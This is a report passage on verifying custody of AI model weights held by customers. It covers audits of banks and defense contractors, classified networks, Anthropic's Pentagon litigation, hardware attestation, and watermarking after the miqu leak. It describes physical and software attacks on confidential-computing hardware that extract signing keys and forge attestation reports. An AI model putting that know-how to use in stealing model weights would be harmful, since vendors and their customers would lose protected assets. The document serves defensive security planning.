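| The customer explains its security in a meeting | Some US banks, for their most sensitive information | Everything the speaker doesn't know or leaves out |

Redaction would work quite well for access logs. A hospital could replace each employee's name with a fixed code, and its personnel department would use the same codes in the list of people who have left. The assessor could then see, for example, that employee 17 left on March 3 and that somebody used employee 17's account to read the whole weights file on March 9. The hospital would have to reveal the name only if the assessor needed to investigate further.

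Banks would also want to remove internal network addresses, as SIFMA recommends. Removing them would hide where a copy went, which may be the most important fact in the log. The bank could instead label each destination as an approved model server, another internal machine or an outside address. These labels would reveal little about the network, and the assessor could still see which transfers to ask about.

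The customer could also delete an embarrassing log entry before the assessor arrives. If the customer sends the assessor a hash of each day's log as soon as the day ends, the assessor can detect later changes because the log will no longer match the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. However, an administrator who controls the logging system could still keep an entry out of the log before it is hashed.

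In a supervised session, the customer's engineer operates the computer while the assessor watches. SIFMA describes screen-sharing and visits in which regulators read data on the bank's own devices. For an audit of model weights, the assessor should choose the servers and dates during the session, since a customer that knows them in advance can fix or hide problems beforehand. For example, the assessor could ask to see who has download rights on the registry, then have the engineer open three backup sets picked at random. This could take an afternoon, and no bank document would have to leave the building.

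The assessor's report to the vendor can be short. The vendor needs to know how many copies the assessor found, which required controls were missing and whether any access remained unexplained, but it doesn't need a map of the network. The customer will want to read the report first, partly to remove any supervisory findings or patient information. The contract should therefore let the assessor tell the vendor if the customer has removed anything else.

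The contract must also specify what happens when the assessor finds a problem. Banks will resist an audit that mainly produces evidence for a lawsuit. The US guidance on suppliers combines the bank's right to audit with the supplier's duty to fix what the audit finds, and a vendor could offer its customers similar terms. A bank might get 30 days to close old accounts or encrypt a backup before the weakness counted as a breach of contract, but only a day or two to explain a missing copy. The assessor would then check the repair, which the Office for Civil Rights seldom did after its own audits.

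## Can a vendor check a defense contractor or a classified network?

A vendor can inspect a US defense contractor's ordinary office network if the contract allows it. It can check the contractor's classified systems only if it has employees with security clearances and the government accepts its reason for visiting. On a government classified network, the vendor learns only what the agency decides to tell it. Anthropic told a US court in April 2026 that it can't access its models on such networks or see how people use them. The weights may still be safer there than on the vendor's own servers, but the vendor can't confirm this.

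### Who may enter and who may read the logs

A large contractor may run several networks in one building, and the rules depend on which one holds the weights. The ordinary network handles email, payroll and often "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that the government restricts but does not classify. The contractor decides who visits. It must escort visitors and keep a record of them, but no defense rule bars a software vendor's auditor.

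The auditor generally shouldn't see the controlled information, because access has to serve a lawful government purpose, and protecting a vendor's property probably isn't one. Like a hospital, the contractor can limit what it shows on screen to a list of accounts and the access log for the weights.

Export law also limits whom the vendor can send, because letting a foreign person see controlled technical data counts as an export even inside the US. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons. If Mistral wanted to send a French engineer on a work visa, the contractor would need an export license or a reliable way to keep the engineer from seeing such data.

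The rules are much stricter in a cleared facility, where a contractor works on classified material. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) approves and inspects these facilities. A visitor who will see classified material needs a personal clearance and a "need to know", and an auditor who wants to count copies may not meet the second requirement unless the government customer agrees. With rare exceptions, only U.S. citizens can get a clearance, so a permanent resident usually couldn't audit the classified network, even if they were allowed to audit the office network.

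The vendor's company usually needs a clearance too, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A foreign-owned vendor must also insulate its classified work from its owners, often through a US subsidiary with its own board. Cohere and Mistral would probably have to do this.

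Logs are also difficult because staff normally treat anything that comes off a classified system as classified until somebody has reviewed it. That would include redacted logs and even a daily hash of a log. A reviewer could probably approve a short hash quickly, but if it didn't match, the vendor would need someone with a security clearance to find out why.

On a government's own classified network, the agency controls the machines and who has access to them. A security clearance makes a vendor's employee eligible for access, but the agency still decides whether to grant it.

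| Where the weights are | Who decides whether the vendor may enter | Who may read the logs | What the vendor's staff need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's ordinary network | The contractor | The vendor's auditor, if they contain no controlled information | US-person status or an export license, if they could see export-controlled data |
| Contractor's cleared facility | The contractor, under government security rules | Cleared people who need them for their work | Citizenship, a clearance and an accepted need to know |
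| Government classified network | The agency | Whomever the agency chooses | The same, plus the agency's permission |

A vendor could check part of even a classified installation. If a customer built the modest installation described earlier on a classified network, the machine used to download the weights would normally stay on an unclassified one. An auditor without a clearance could therefore inspect that machine and confirm that it had been wiped. The auditor could not inspect the other ten of the installation's eleven copies, including the one on the drive, which security staff would normally treat as classified once it had been connected to the classified system.

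### Contractors that grade their own security

Since the end of 2017, defense contractors that handle controlled information have had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Several of these, such as access logs, limits on portable drives and a second proof of identity at login, would also protect weights. But the requirements apply only to systems that handle or protect the government's information. A contractor that keeps a model on a research server outside that boundary can meet every requirement and still leave the weights poorly protected.

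For most of this period, contractors have graded themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it doesn't meet, so the score can fall to minus 203. The contractor enters its score in a government database that vendors can't search, but a vendor could ask the contractor for the score before delivering a model.

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the contractors it had examined didn't consistently require a second proof of identity, protect data on portable drives or review activity on their systems. These weaknesses would make it easier to steal a model. The department's contracting offices also had no process for checking for them.

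A contractor's self-graded score can be very wrong. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was minus 142, meaning it had lost about four-fifths of the points it could lose. MORSECORP didn't correct the entry until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The department doesn't publish individual contractors' scores, so outsiders can't tell how common such gaps are.

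The False Claims Act lets the government sue over false claims of compliance and recover three times its losses from a company that lied to get paid. The table lists six settlements that the Justice Department announced with defense contractors, universities and an investor.

| Who paid | Year | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with security requirements |
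| Penn State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | It left required controls out and didn't carry out its plans to add them |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | It failed to meet security requirements and left a false score in place |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | An internal system used for 29 defense contracts lacked required controls |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital | 2025 | $1.75 million | They gave a software company in Egypt files with sensitive defense information |
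| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that didn't really exist |

Settlements are little help in estimating how many contractors overstate their security, since they include only contractors who were caught. Whistleblowers started five of the six cases, and the sixth followed the companies' own disclosure. A vendor might therefore learn more from talking to a contractor's security staff than from reading its score, and could give them a confidential way to report a problem with the weights.

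None of the settlement money goes to a software vendor. The law gives contractors a reason to be careful about what they tell the government, but a false answer to a vendor's questionnaire is normally just a matter between the two companies.

### What the certification program changes

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to stop relying on contractors' own word. It has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protection, which contractors assess themselves. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, with either a self-assessment or an independent assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check. A senior official of the contractor must also confirm each year that it still complies, which makes it harder to blame a false score on a junior employee.

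The program began with self-assessments in November 2025. Independent assessments were due to become mandatory for many contractors on November 10, 2026, but the department suspended that phase in July and started a 60-day review (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) confirmed that the self-assessments would continue. *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reported that the suspension was still in place at the end of August, and *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (MeriTalk) described it as continuing around the start of October, after the 60 days had run out.

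A shortage of assessors would have caused trouble anyway. In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100, while experts thought the program needed thousands. The department had estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an independent Level 2 assessment. Each company would need a new one every three years, so 100 assessors would each have to complete about 255 a year, or roughly one every working day.

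Certificates still have some value despite the pause. MeriTalk reported that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out these assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) draws on surveys by companies that sell compliance products, so the results may exaggerate the need for help. But the gap between contractors' confidence and their ability to prove compliance matters to a vendor, because it has to judge a contractor by its evidence.

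Without waiting for the Pentagon, a vendor could use its license to require that a contractor have an independent Level 2 certificate covering the servers that hold the weights. Even then, the contractor can receive a conditional certificate with as few as 88 of the 110 points and take up to 180 days to close the remaining gaps. The assessors also have no reason to search for extra copies of a model.

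### Terms that change when the buyer is an agency

When a government agency is the customer, federal law changes parts of the vendor's standard contract. The Defense Department's purchasing rules still have it buy commercial software under the seller's usual license, unless that license conflicts with federal procurement law or doesn't meet the department's needs. A duty to keep weights confidential would normally be allowed under those rules.

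Federal agencies usually can't indemnify a vendor, which means promising to cover its losses. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so an agency can't promise to pay an unknown sum if a model leaks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs price lists that many agencies buy from, has a standard clause that also narrows several other license terms.

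| Vendor's usual term | What the federal rules do to it |
|---|---|
| The customer pays for an audit that finds a breach | The vendor pays for any audit it requests |
| The customer pays extra fees found in an audit | The agency can dispute them and owes nothing until the dispute ends |
| The customer indemnifies the vendor | The promise is unenforceable if it would break the Anti-Deficiency Act |
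| The vendor suspends the license after a breach | The vendor generally has to file a claim and keep performing |
| The vendor changes the terms on its website | A material change needs the agency's agreement |

The clause preserves the vendor's audit right, but the vendor can't threaten to turn off the model if the agency refuses an audit. Mistral's rule on audit costs would also be unenforceable against an agency that buys on these terms. The government has been rewriting its purchasing regulations since 2025, so the wording can differ between contracts.

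In return, vendors get a protection that a private contract can't provide, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization. The threat of prosecution may deter a clerk or an engineer more than a confidentiality clause that somebody else signed, although it doesn't help the vendor find the leak. Suing the government for compensation is a separate and harder matter.

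In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language covers how a model is used, so it shouldn't affect a duty to guard the weights, but an official could argue that installing a second copy on another network is also a lawful use. A careful vendor would limit the number and location of copies in a separate clause.

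None of these terms binds a private contractor that buys a license for its own business. An aircraft maker, for example, can promise to pay for audits, indemnify the vendor and stop using the model on a day's notice. But when a contractor works for the government, federal terms can also apply to its suppliers. According to the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic to also let its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". A contractor in that position would probably ask its AI vendor for matching language.

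### What Anthropic can see of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced the best public evidence of what a vendor knows about a model on a classified network. The company has worked with the US military since June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Scientific American reported that Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform approved for information up to "secret". According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Pentagon staff used it through Palantir's software.

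If that description is right, several organizations stood between Anthropic and its weights. Amazon ran the machines, Palantir provided access to the model, and the military used it. Anthropic's contracts with such partners are private, so outsiders don't know what the partners promised about copies of the weights.

The dispute was over two contractual limits that Anthropic refused to drop, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and excluded it from defense work, and the Pentagon ordered its products off military systems. Part of the justification was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic went to court, the judges asked whether it could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

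Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, that once Claude is running on a classified system, the company can't see how people use it, can't change it or turn it off, and its staff can't log in. The Pentagon alone decides whether to admit cleared Anthropic engineers, who work under its supervision.

The evidence for this claim is fairly strong, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, since it was defending itself against an accusation of possible sabotage. In the parallel California case, the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model, and wrote that the government had backed away from its theory of a hidden way in. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts. The version of Claude made for national security customers has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

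The lawyers were arguing about sabotage, so the filings don't discuss who could copy the weights. But a company that can't log in probably couldn't count the copies, read the access log or search a backup for last year's model. If someone with administrator rights put the file on a portable drive, Anthropic would apparently find out only if one of its partners or the government told it, or if the model turned up somewhere else. The partners may send Anthropic custody reports that never came up in court.

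The same evidence shows that users aren't the only people who handle a model. Before the military approves a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it without Anthropic's supervision. Testers may not need the weights file, since most tests involve sending prompts. But somebody has to install each version for them, and every installation is another place where a copy of the weights can remain.

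### The court rulings and what they could mean for custody controls

Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two laws. On August 27, 2026, the California court set aside a designation under a narrower defense statute and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a broader 2018 procurement law allowed the exclusion.

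Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. The case was still open on November 16, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

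The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military can't use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had a kill switch. Under this reading, even a supplier with good motives can be a risk if it may manipulate a product in a way that denies the user some function.

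This could make it harder for vendors to protect their weights. Suppose a vendor disables stolen copies by building its model to stop running unless it receives a new license code every month. A security official could see this as giving the supplier the power to switch off a military system. The law also covers the risk that somebody may extract data from a product or use it for surveillance, so a program that sends access logs to the vendor could raise suspicion too.

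No court has ruled on a custody control of this kind, and the majority was dealing with limits on what Claude would do. Judge Henderson's dissent would help vendors because she thought the law covers deceptive, subversive acts and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Anthropic makes a related argument in its petition, warning that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). For now, a vendor would be wise to describe any such control in the contract and let the agency test it or turn it off.

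A vendor can cause trouble just by asking questions. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A vendor trying to locate its weights should therefore ask only about copies, accounts and drives, and not about what the model is used for.

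### Whether the weights are safer on a classified network

A vendor arguably has less to worry about on a classified network than anywhere else. The government investigates people before giving them access, restricts the devices they can bring in and can send them to prison for taking secrets out. Such a network should already have much of what RAND's highest security level, SL5, requires, while the estimate cited earlier put most leading AI labs only between SL2 and SL3.

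The government also wants to protect the model for its own reasons. If a version has been fine-tuned on classified records, a leak would expose those records along with the vendor's work. An ordinary commercial customer loses much less when a vendor's model leaks.

But classified networks do leak, and the best comparison for model weights is a theft from the CIA. In 2016, CIA employee Joshua Schulte copied the agency's secret hacking tools from an isolated network. The CIA's internal review found that he took at least 180 gigabytes, nearly the size of the 200-gigabyte example model from earlier sections. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on portable drives. It learned of the loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. According to the review, if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might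 still not have known.

A vendor in Anthropic's position couldn't have discovered any of those weaknesses from outside. The CIA has presumably fixed them, and other agencies may never have had them. A classified network probably protects the weights better than most corporate data centers do, particularly against ordinary criminals. Comparing it with the vendor's own servers is harder, because neither side can freely inspect the other's logs.

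The vendor can ask the agency for a short unclassified statement. Once a year, a government security officer could confirm that all copies are on approved machines, that only people on an approved list can read the weights file, and that someone has checked the backups. The officer might refuse to give the number of copies, which could reveal the size of the system, but could still confirm that it is within the license limit. If a cloud company or contractor runs the machines, the vendor can require a similar statement from that company, subject to the same secrecy rules.

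The vendor has the most influence before it delivers the weights. It can ask to have a cleared engineer present at the installation, or supply a smaller model if the answers about security are poor. After delivery, the vendor depends on what the agency is willing to confirm.

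## Can evidence from the hardware replace an inspection?

Hardware evidence can replace part of an inspection. It can show a vendor that a particular machine started approved software before receiving the key to the weights. It can't show that the software is safe, that nobody has tampered with the machine, or that no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere. No published license seems to accept this kind of evidence as proof that a customer has kept its promises.

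Under an ordinary license, the vendor hands over readable weights and later asks whether the customer protected them. With attestation, the vendor delivers an encrypted file and withholds the key until a machine proves which software it is running. The machine proves this with a report signed by its own chips. NVIDIA recommends this design to vendors who want to put closed models in customers' buildings. The customer can't read the weights, and the vendor doesn't see the prompts or answers.

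In the modest installation with eleven copies, most would then matter much less. The seven stored copies of the original would be encrypted and useless without the key. The two in accelerator memory would be usable only inside the protected environment. The fine-tuned and compressed versions are harder to protect because making them requires readable weights. The customer would have to make them inside the protected environment or have the vendor make them.

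### How the Weight Custody Manifest works

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this kind of key release. It is still a developer preview. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes it in detail. Imran Siddique, who wrote that account, is OPAQUE's Chief Platform Officer (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it is the developer's description of its own product.

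Suppose a hospital licenses a model under WCM. The vendor and a custodian first sign a manifest, which identifies the weights and lists measurements of the software that may run them. A measurement identifies software much as a hash identifies a file. The manifest also specifies what evidence the hardware must provide.

The custodian runs the key broker, the service that decides whether to release the key. If the hospital is its own custodian, its administrators control the service that is supposed to keep the weights from them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator as a threat that its similar design doesn't stop. A vendor would therefore want to run the broker itself or choose an outside company to run it.

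When the hospital's server requests the key, the broker sends it a single-use challenge so that nobody can reuse evidence from an earlier request. The server's processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement of the software and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the graphics chip also provides evidence, which matters because the weights spend most of their time there.

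The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the measurement is on the list. It uses the manifest it already has on file, since an attacker could otherwise write a more permissive one and sign it correctly. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key from the report. Only the software that requested the model key can decrypt it, so an attacker who passes along another machine's evidence can't read it.

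The server must then renew its authorization at preset intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key from its memory. The broker can't watch this happen and relies on the approved software to do it. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that a status change in a Python program doesn't prove that a production server has cleared its memory.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a design in which an emergency repair that changes a measured component stops the release of keys until someone has reviewed and approved the new version. A hospital that patches its server on Saturday night could be without its model until the vendor's staff return on Monday. The license should set a deadline for the vendor to approve a patch.

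### What OPAQUE and others have tested

In the public WCM example, the broker releases a placeholder key to software on the approved list and refuses a second request from software with a different measurement. The example uses made-up evidence and loads no model, and Pogorelec points out that the broker and the server run in the same ordinary Python process.

WCM also comes with 91 conformance checks, and the reference software passes all of them. The checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. They help a programmer see whether the code applies the rules correctly, but they don't test whether a real chip keeps the key secret.

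OPAQUE separately reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, though it comes from the company. Also, a cloud provider guards its own machines, while a hospital's staff and contractors can enter the room where the hospital keeps its server.

The general method has more support than WCM does. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that the security company Fortanix built and validated on Dell servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell graphics chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two uses of the company's technology to protect weights on customers' premises, one by Dell and SpaceXAI and the other by Fortanix and the voice-AI company Deepgram. Google's Gemini also uses confidential computing when it runs on Cirrascale's isolated servers.

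Cohere's *Security Model* covers a hosted service in which attestation protects the customer instead of the model's owner. Customers check the hardware evidence before they send any data, so they don't have to trust Cohere with their prompts. For private deployment, Cohere's public instructions rely on a license ID, though its private contracts may add something stronger.

### Which duties the evidence covers

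The table lists common contract duties and what attestation can contribute to verifying each one, assuming that the chips are genuine and nobody has extracted their signing keys.

| Customer's duty | What attestation can show | What the vendor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | The software that the machine loaded matches the approved version | Whether that software is safe |
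| Use the model only while authorized | When the machine last renewed, and when its authorization ends | Whether someone took the key or the weights before then |
| Stay within the licensed number of servers | How many machines received the key | Whether unencrypted weights are running elsewhere |
| Keep administrators away from the weights | The protection that blocks their ordinary tools was on | Whether the people with access to the room or the broker are honest |
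| Protect the machines from tampering | Very little | Whether somebody has attached a device |
| Make no unauthorized copies | Nothing about copies outside the protected environment | Whether anyone copied the weights before encryption |
| Report leaks | Failed requests for the key | Whether a successful attack has occurred |

The evidence is strongest on the first three duties. It's also fairly easy to share, because NVIDIA recommends logging details such as the machine's identity, the software version, the time and the broker's decision, but not prompts, keys or customer data. A bank that couldn't let an outsider browse its servers might agree to send this record every month, after removing any machine names it considers sensitive.

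Approved software can still leak the weights. If the vendor approves a server program that can export the model, an engineer can export it while the hardware correctly reports that the approved program is running. A bug that exposes the weights has the same effect. An intruder who takes over the program after it starts doesn't change the measurement the processor took at launch.

Somebody therefore has to review the program before the vendor approves it, which is easier if the code is public. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that loads secret weights, so anyone can read the code that handles them. For secret components, an auditor program runs tests inside protected hardware and signs the results, and evidence from the running server shows that it loaded the file that was tested. A customer could learn how well a model resists malicious prompts, for example, without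 seeing the weights. A vendor might use the same method to show that its secret server code had passed a test for export functions, but a test can miss a function that nobody thought to look for.

Hardware evidence does not help with an unencrypted copy that already exists. If a customer received readable weights in 2025 and moved to encrypted ones in 2027, an old backup tape would still contain a working model, and the attestation records would show no sign of it. A search might find the tape, and a hidden mark in each customer's copy might help trace a leak from it.

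### Physical attacks on the chips

Confidential computing was designed mainly to protect a program from the software around it, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. Intel and AMD exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine from their threat models. That is a serious gap for a model vendor, because the customer owns the machine.

In September 2025, KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. They placed a small circuit board, which cost less than 50 euros, between a server's processor and its memory and used it to get secrets out of protected Intel and AMD systems. The attack leaves no trace, so an inspector who arrived after someone had removed the board would find no evidence of it.

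In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and Seto's team extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that the official checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could then use the key to sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection, by presenting evidence from a different computer's graphics chip.

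A false report is worse for a vendor than a missing one, because the broker would send the key to an unprotected machine and record a successful, compliant release. Pogorelec makes the same point about WCM, where no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip.

The flaw lies in how current processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that an update can't correct it on existing processors. Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes this year (*TEE Anchor*). Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract the root secret of an older generation of AMD server chips. A vendor's policy should at least exclude chips with known flaws of this kind.

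Sakurai proposes that organizations sign certificates for the chips in their own machines. Anyone checking the evidence could then confirm that a report came from a particular organization's server, such as a bank's, and not from an attacker's machine. But the proposal assumes that attackers can't physically reach those machines. A vendor can't assume this about a customer's machines, because the customer's own technician may try to steal the weights.

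A list of approved chips would still help. Suppose an intruder downloads the encrypted weights from a hospital and has a hacked server at home that can sign false reports. Sakurai argues that even a false report remains tied to the chip whose signing key the intruder stole. If the broker accepts reports only from the hospital's two servers, the intruder would need someone in the server room to tamper with one of them, which is much harder to arrange from another country.

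Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips encrypt the weights in memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell chips, where access rules keep other programs from reading them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100, a Hopper chip, but reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) criticizes NVIDIA for disclosing too little about its design for outsiders to evaluate it. The chips' memory is inside the same package as the graphics processor, so it's probably much harder to tap than an ordinary memory module, which plugs into a socket.

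The encryption is still useful because it stops an administrator from copying the file to a laptop, which is much more likely than a technician fitting a custom circuit board. But the vendor still needs promises about locked racks, cameras and escorted repairs, and some way to check them.

### Renewal on an air-gapped network

On a connected machine, renewal can run automatically. The server contacts the broker, which checks the chip makers' latest revocations. An air-gapped server can't reach outside services, so the customer needs a broker on its own side of the gap and someone to carry fresh data across.

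NVIDIA offers software that stores local copies of the two lists a broker needs, one of the known good versions of NVIDIA's firmware and drivers and one showing which certificates are still valid. Companies that store such data as part of a product must warn users that NVIDIA may have updated it since. Fortanix claims in a marketing post that its attestation works offline.

Verification fails if the local lists are missing or have expired, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. The parties must therefore choose how old the data may be. Suppose a courier brings new lists and a new authorization every 30 days. If a chip maker revokes a certificate the day after a visit, the broker will accept it for another 29 days. If the vendor cancels the license that day, the model can also run for 29 more days. Weekly visits would cut the delay to six days but take 52 trips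 a year instead of about 12, and a late courier could shut down the hospital's model.

The clock is another weak point. WCM needs a suitable source of time, and on an isolated network the customer normally sets the clocks. An administrator who could turn back the clock the server relies on could make a 30-day authorization last indefinitely. The vendor could supply a tamper-resistant device containing both the broker's keys and a clock, but it would sit in the customer's building and need physical protection too.

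Military customers may see a monthly renewal as an off switch. A possible compromise is a long authorization that the agency's own security officer can renew. The vendor would then be relying on the officer's word again, but the hardware would still keep ordinary administrators from reading the weights.

### Whether any license accepts the records as proof

The published terms of Mistral, Cohere and the other vendors discussed earlier don't treat attestation records as proof of compliance. Private contracts for models that already run in protected hardware, such as Gemini, may well do so, but their terms aren't public.

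Even NVIDIA's license for its attestation software, last modified in September 2026, relies on traditional audits. The customer must keep usage records for at least three years after its subscription ends and let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect them. Audits can take place once a year, or more often if an earlier one found a violation. They are mostly about fees and not about model weights, so the license is only weak evidence of what model vendors do. Both sides also acknowledge in the license that "no technology is absolutely secure".

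A vendor could reasonably accept the records as evidence of compliance with some duties and keep its right to inspect for the rest. For example, a bank with two servers that each renew once a day would produce 730 renewal records a year. If the records were complete, the vendor could skip the yearly search for unapproved software and send someone only to check the locks, the cameras and the insides of the two machines. If a server missed nine days of renewals while employees kept getting answers from the model, the bank would have to explain how the model was still running.

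## Can a leaked copy be traced to the customer that held it?

A vendor can often trace a leaked copy if it put a different hidden mark, called a per-customer watermark, in each customer's weights before delivery. In published tests, the best methods identify the right customer almost every time, even after someone has compressed or lightly retrained the model. A thief can probably avoid being traced by training a new model on the stolen one's answers. A correct match shows only whose copy leaked, so the vendor must still establish who took it and whether the customer broke the contract.

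### The miqu leak

The best-known leak by a customer was of a Mistral model. On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a quantized (compressed) model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, under the name miqu-1-70b. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. People soon suspected that it came from Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and did very well on tests. Some read "miqu" as short for "Mistral quantized".

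On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post that VentureBeat and Slashdot quoted. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

The case is weak evidence that watermarks work. Mensch didn't explain in his post how Mistral had identified the customer. Mistral may have used the watermark, but with so few customers, delivery records or a phone call could have been enough. It's also unclear whether Mistral delivered the model in compressed form or the customer compressed it later.

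Mistral doesn't seem to have asked Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch commented there that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get it taken down. Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat mentioned legal action, and no lawsuit over the leak is publicly known. Mistral may have settled the matter privately with its customer.

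Other users did ask for the model's removal, but in Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the upload page, some people replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Somebody converted the leak back to an uncompressed format, and others built on that version. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* describes a fine-tuned version, and Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a model that combines layers of the leaked model with layers of another. The page for the combined model was still online in August 2026, so the leaked weights almost certainly remain available in some form.

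No later leak by a customer seems to be public. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, November 2026) cites only two leaks, those of miqu and Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent within days of its release to approved researchers. Vendors and customers may have kept other leaks secret.

Customers who get Mistral's weights through a partner now acknowledge, under Section 2.5(c) of the partner terms, that Mistral AI uses measures "such as watermarking" so that each model it supplies with access to the weights can be traced. The clause doesn't commit Mistral to using a different mark for each customer, although an identical mark in every copy would be little help in tracing a leak to one customer. The terms also forbid customers to bypass security mechanisms, which probably covers removing the mark.

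### Proving that the model is the vendor's

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a method's ability to prove who owns a model, to identify which recipient's copy it is, and to survive changes to the model. A method can be excellent at one of these and useless for another.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) proves ownership with text that the model has memorized. The vendor fine-tunes its model on 100 ordinary news articles and trains a second model on similar articles for comparison. To test a suspect model, the vendor slightly rewords each of the 100 articles and measures how much more probable the suspect model finds the original wording. An unusually large gap, compared with the second model's, suggests that the suspect model was trained on that article.

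In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the method correctly identified 97 to 100 percent of the memorized articles, at a setting where it misidentified at most 5 percent of unseen ones as memorized. An unmarked model would therefore match at most about five of the 100 articles, while a marked one would match nearly all of them. These results are for unaltered models. The test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many online services don't reveal.

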